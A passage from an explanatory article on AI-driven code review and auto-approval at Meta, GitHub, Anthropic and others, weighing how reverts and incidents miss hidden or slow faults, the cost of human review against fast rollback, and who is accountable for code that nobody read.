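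InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes GreenLight as an open-source take on RADAR. It lets an AI reviewer approve changes by the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. RADAR's rules exclude open-source code, so GreenLight applies the method to a kind of code that Meta had reserved for human reviewers. Restricting it to maintainers reduces the risk, because the author already knows the project and has authority over it. That protection weakens if the maintainer has an agent write the change and doesn't read the result.

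Other teams can now adopt automatic approval much more easily. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot approve changes, though the setting is off by default. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review changes on GitHub, in November. A small company can turn on such a tool in minutes, but it probably won't have a risk score trained on years of its own incidents or a practised way of undoing releases.

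### What reverts and incidents miss

Reverts and incidents are better outcome measures than test scores because they depend on what happens after a change merges. They are still proxies, because somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change. A security hole that no attacker has found, or a subtle error in a report that nobody checks, causes neither a revert nor an incident.

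Both measures are also delayed. A change merged in the last week of September has had little time to fail by the end of the month. When the number of merges is rising quickly, recent changes make up more of the total, so an early count can understate the eventual revert rate.

Engineers can also repair a fault without reverting anything. The Claude Code team sometimes switches off a feature or "fixes forward", merging another change that corrects the first. As agents make such repairs easier, the revert rate could fall while the number of faults stayed the same. Adams and colleagues write that engineers may also fix a regression without recording an incident. They add that some reverts are precautionary, so the revert rate can overcount faults as well as undercount them.

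Slow decay is harder to see. An agent might copy the same calculation into 12 places instead of reusing one function. Every copy works, so there is nothing to revert. A year later, somebody changes only 11 of them, and if that causes an incident, people trace it to the change instead of the original copying. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't directly capture long-term maintainability.

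Counting merged changes doesn't solve this problem. In *Agentic Code Review*, addyo estimates that AI has produced about four times as much code for a tenth more delivered value. If that is roughly right, doubling the number of merges could mean only a small gain for users and a lot more code to maintain.

These gaps matter more once a team uses the measures to decide what to trust or keep. The Claude Code team keeps versions of its reviewer that catch more past incidents. RADAR gives privileges to runbooks that avoid reverts and incidents, so runbooks will lose them if their faults surface quickly but not if their faults stay hidden or emerge slowly.

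### The case for reading less

The people who build these systems reasonably reply that human reading is a poor measure too. An automated process can improve on a tired reviewer without matching an ideal one. Wang calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong and which check would best catch it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to customers, many changes are skimmed rather than read carefully. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it sells automated review, but Cate's audit also suggests it.

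Fast rollback strengthens the argument for less human review. In the invented company, reviewing a change in the riskiest tenth cost $40 and returned $210, because a bad change cost $5,000. If the company could notice and undo bad changes quickly enough to cut that loss to $500, the same review would return only $21, less than it costs. Many faults in an ordinary app can be noticed and undone this quickly, and a staged release limits how many people see them.

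But the calculation applies only to faults that show up quickly and can be undone. If StrongDM's product gives a stranger access to a company's files, withdrawing that access doesn't erase what the stranger has already read. Rollback also doesn't help with a fault that nobody notices. The average loss is therefore a bad guide to which changes people should read, and the Claude Code team's protected list is a better one.

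People can also do more useful work than reading every line. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, part of a training course, describes running the same automated passes on every change and having people judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. People then focus on the questions of intent that programs handle worst, but this works only if they can see what the software does.

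### Who answers for unread code

Stanford Law School asks who is responsible if an access-management system fails because of an error that no person ever saw: the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. It argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work. A supplier could also truthfully tell customers that agents wrote the software and that it passed a satisfaction threshold, but no industry standard specifies how high the threshold should be, and auditors have no method for checking it.

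Stanford Law School notes that software contracts have disclaimed most liability for decades, even when dozens of engineers reviewed every line, so human review never guaranteed customers much of a remedy. It suggests that a confident supplier could offer a warranty tied to scenario coverage or to how closely the simulated services match the real ones. Nobody has done so yet, it says, partly because insurers can't price the risk and investors would see the warranty as extra liability. Such a warranty would at least give the supplier a financial reason to find out whether its scores predict failures.

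Inside a company, somebody can be answerable for a change without having read it. The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it". Whoever merges a change is responsible for it, and the author helps watch the release. RADAR's on-call requirement has a similar purpose. Being responsible gives people a reason to ask for more review when they are unsure, and RADAR lets engineers wait for a human reader even after it has approved a change. But being responsible doesn't teach them to recognize when a change needs more review. Cate hears complaints from reviewers who have to take responsibility for code that colleagues accepted from an agent without thinking. Without a reviewer, nobody may have thought about that code at all, and naming an owner risks the blame-shifting that Green found in public agencies.

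Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which is the second of the two purposes Wang gives for it. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody understands the whole codebase. This is probably true of most large products, and was before agents wrote them. The greater danger is having parts of the code that nobody understands. Stanford Law School raises the concern that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, because the engineers stopped reading code years earlier.

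Agents make that outcome less likely because they can explain unfamiliar code and often repair it. They help least when they misunderstand the code in the same way as the agents that wrote it. Adams and colleagues say their analysis of how knowledge spreads at Meta favours RADAR for now, because the changes it handles differ from those people typically review. They expect the balance may shift as RADAR takes on more. Teams would get little warning from revert rates, since engineers can lose their understanding of a system while it runs well. A team could test for this loss by planting a fault in code that nobody has read and timing how long its engineers take to find it without help from an agent.
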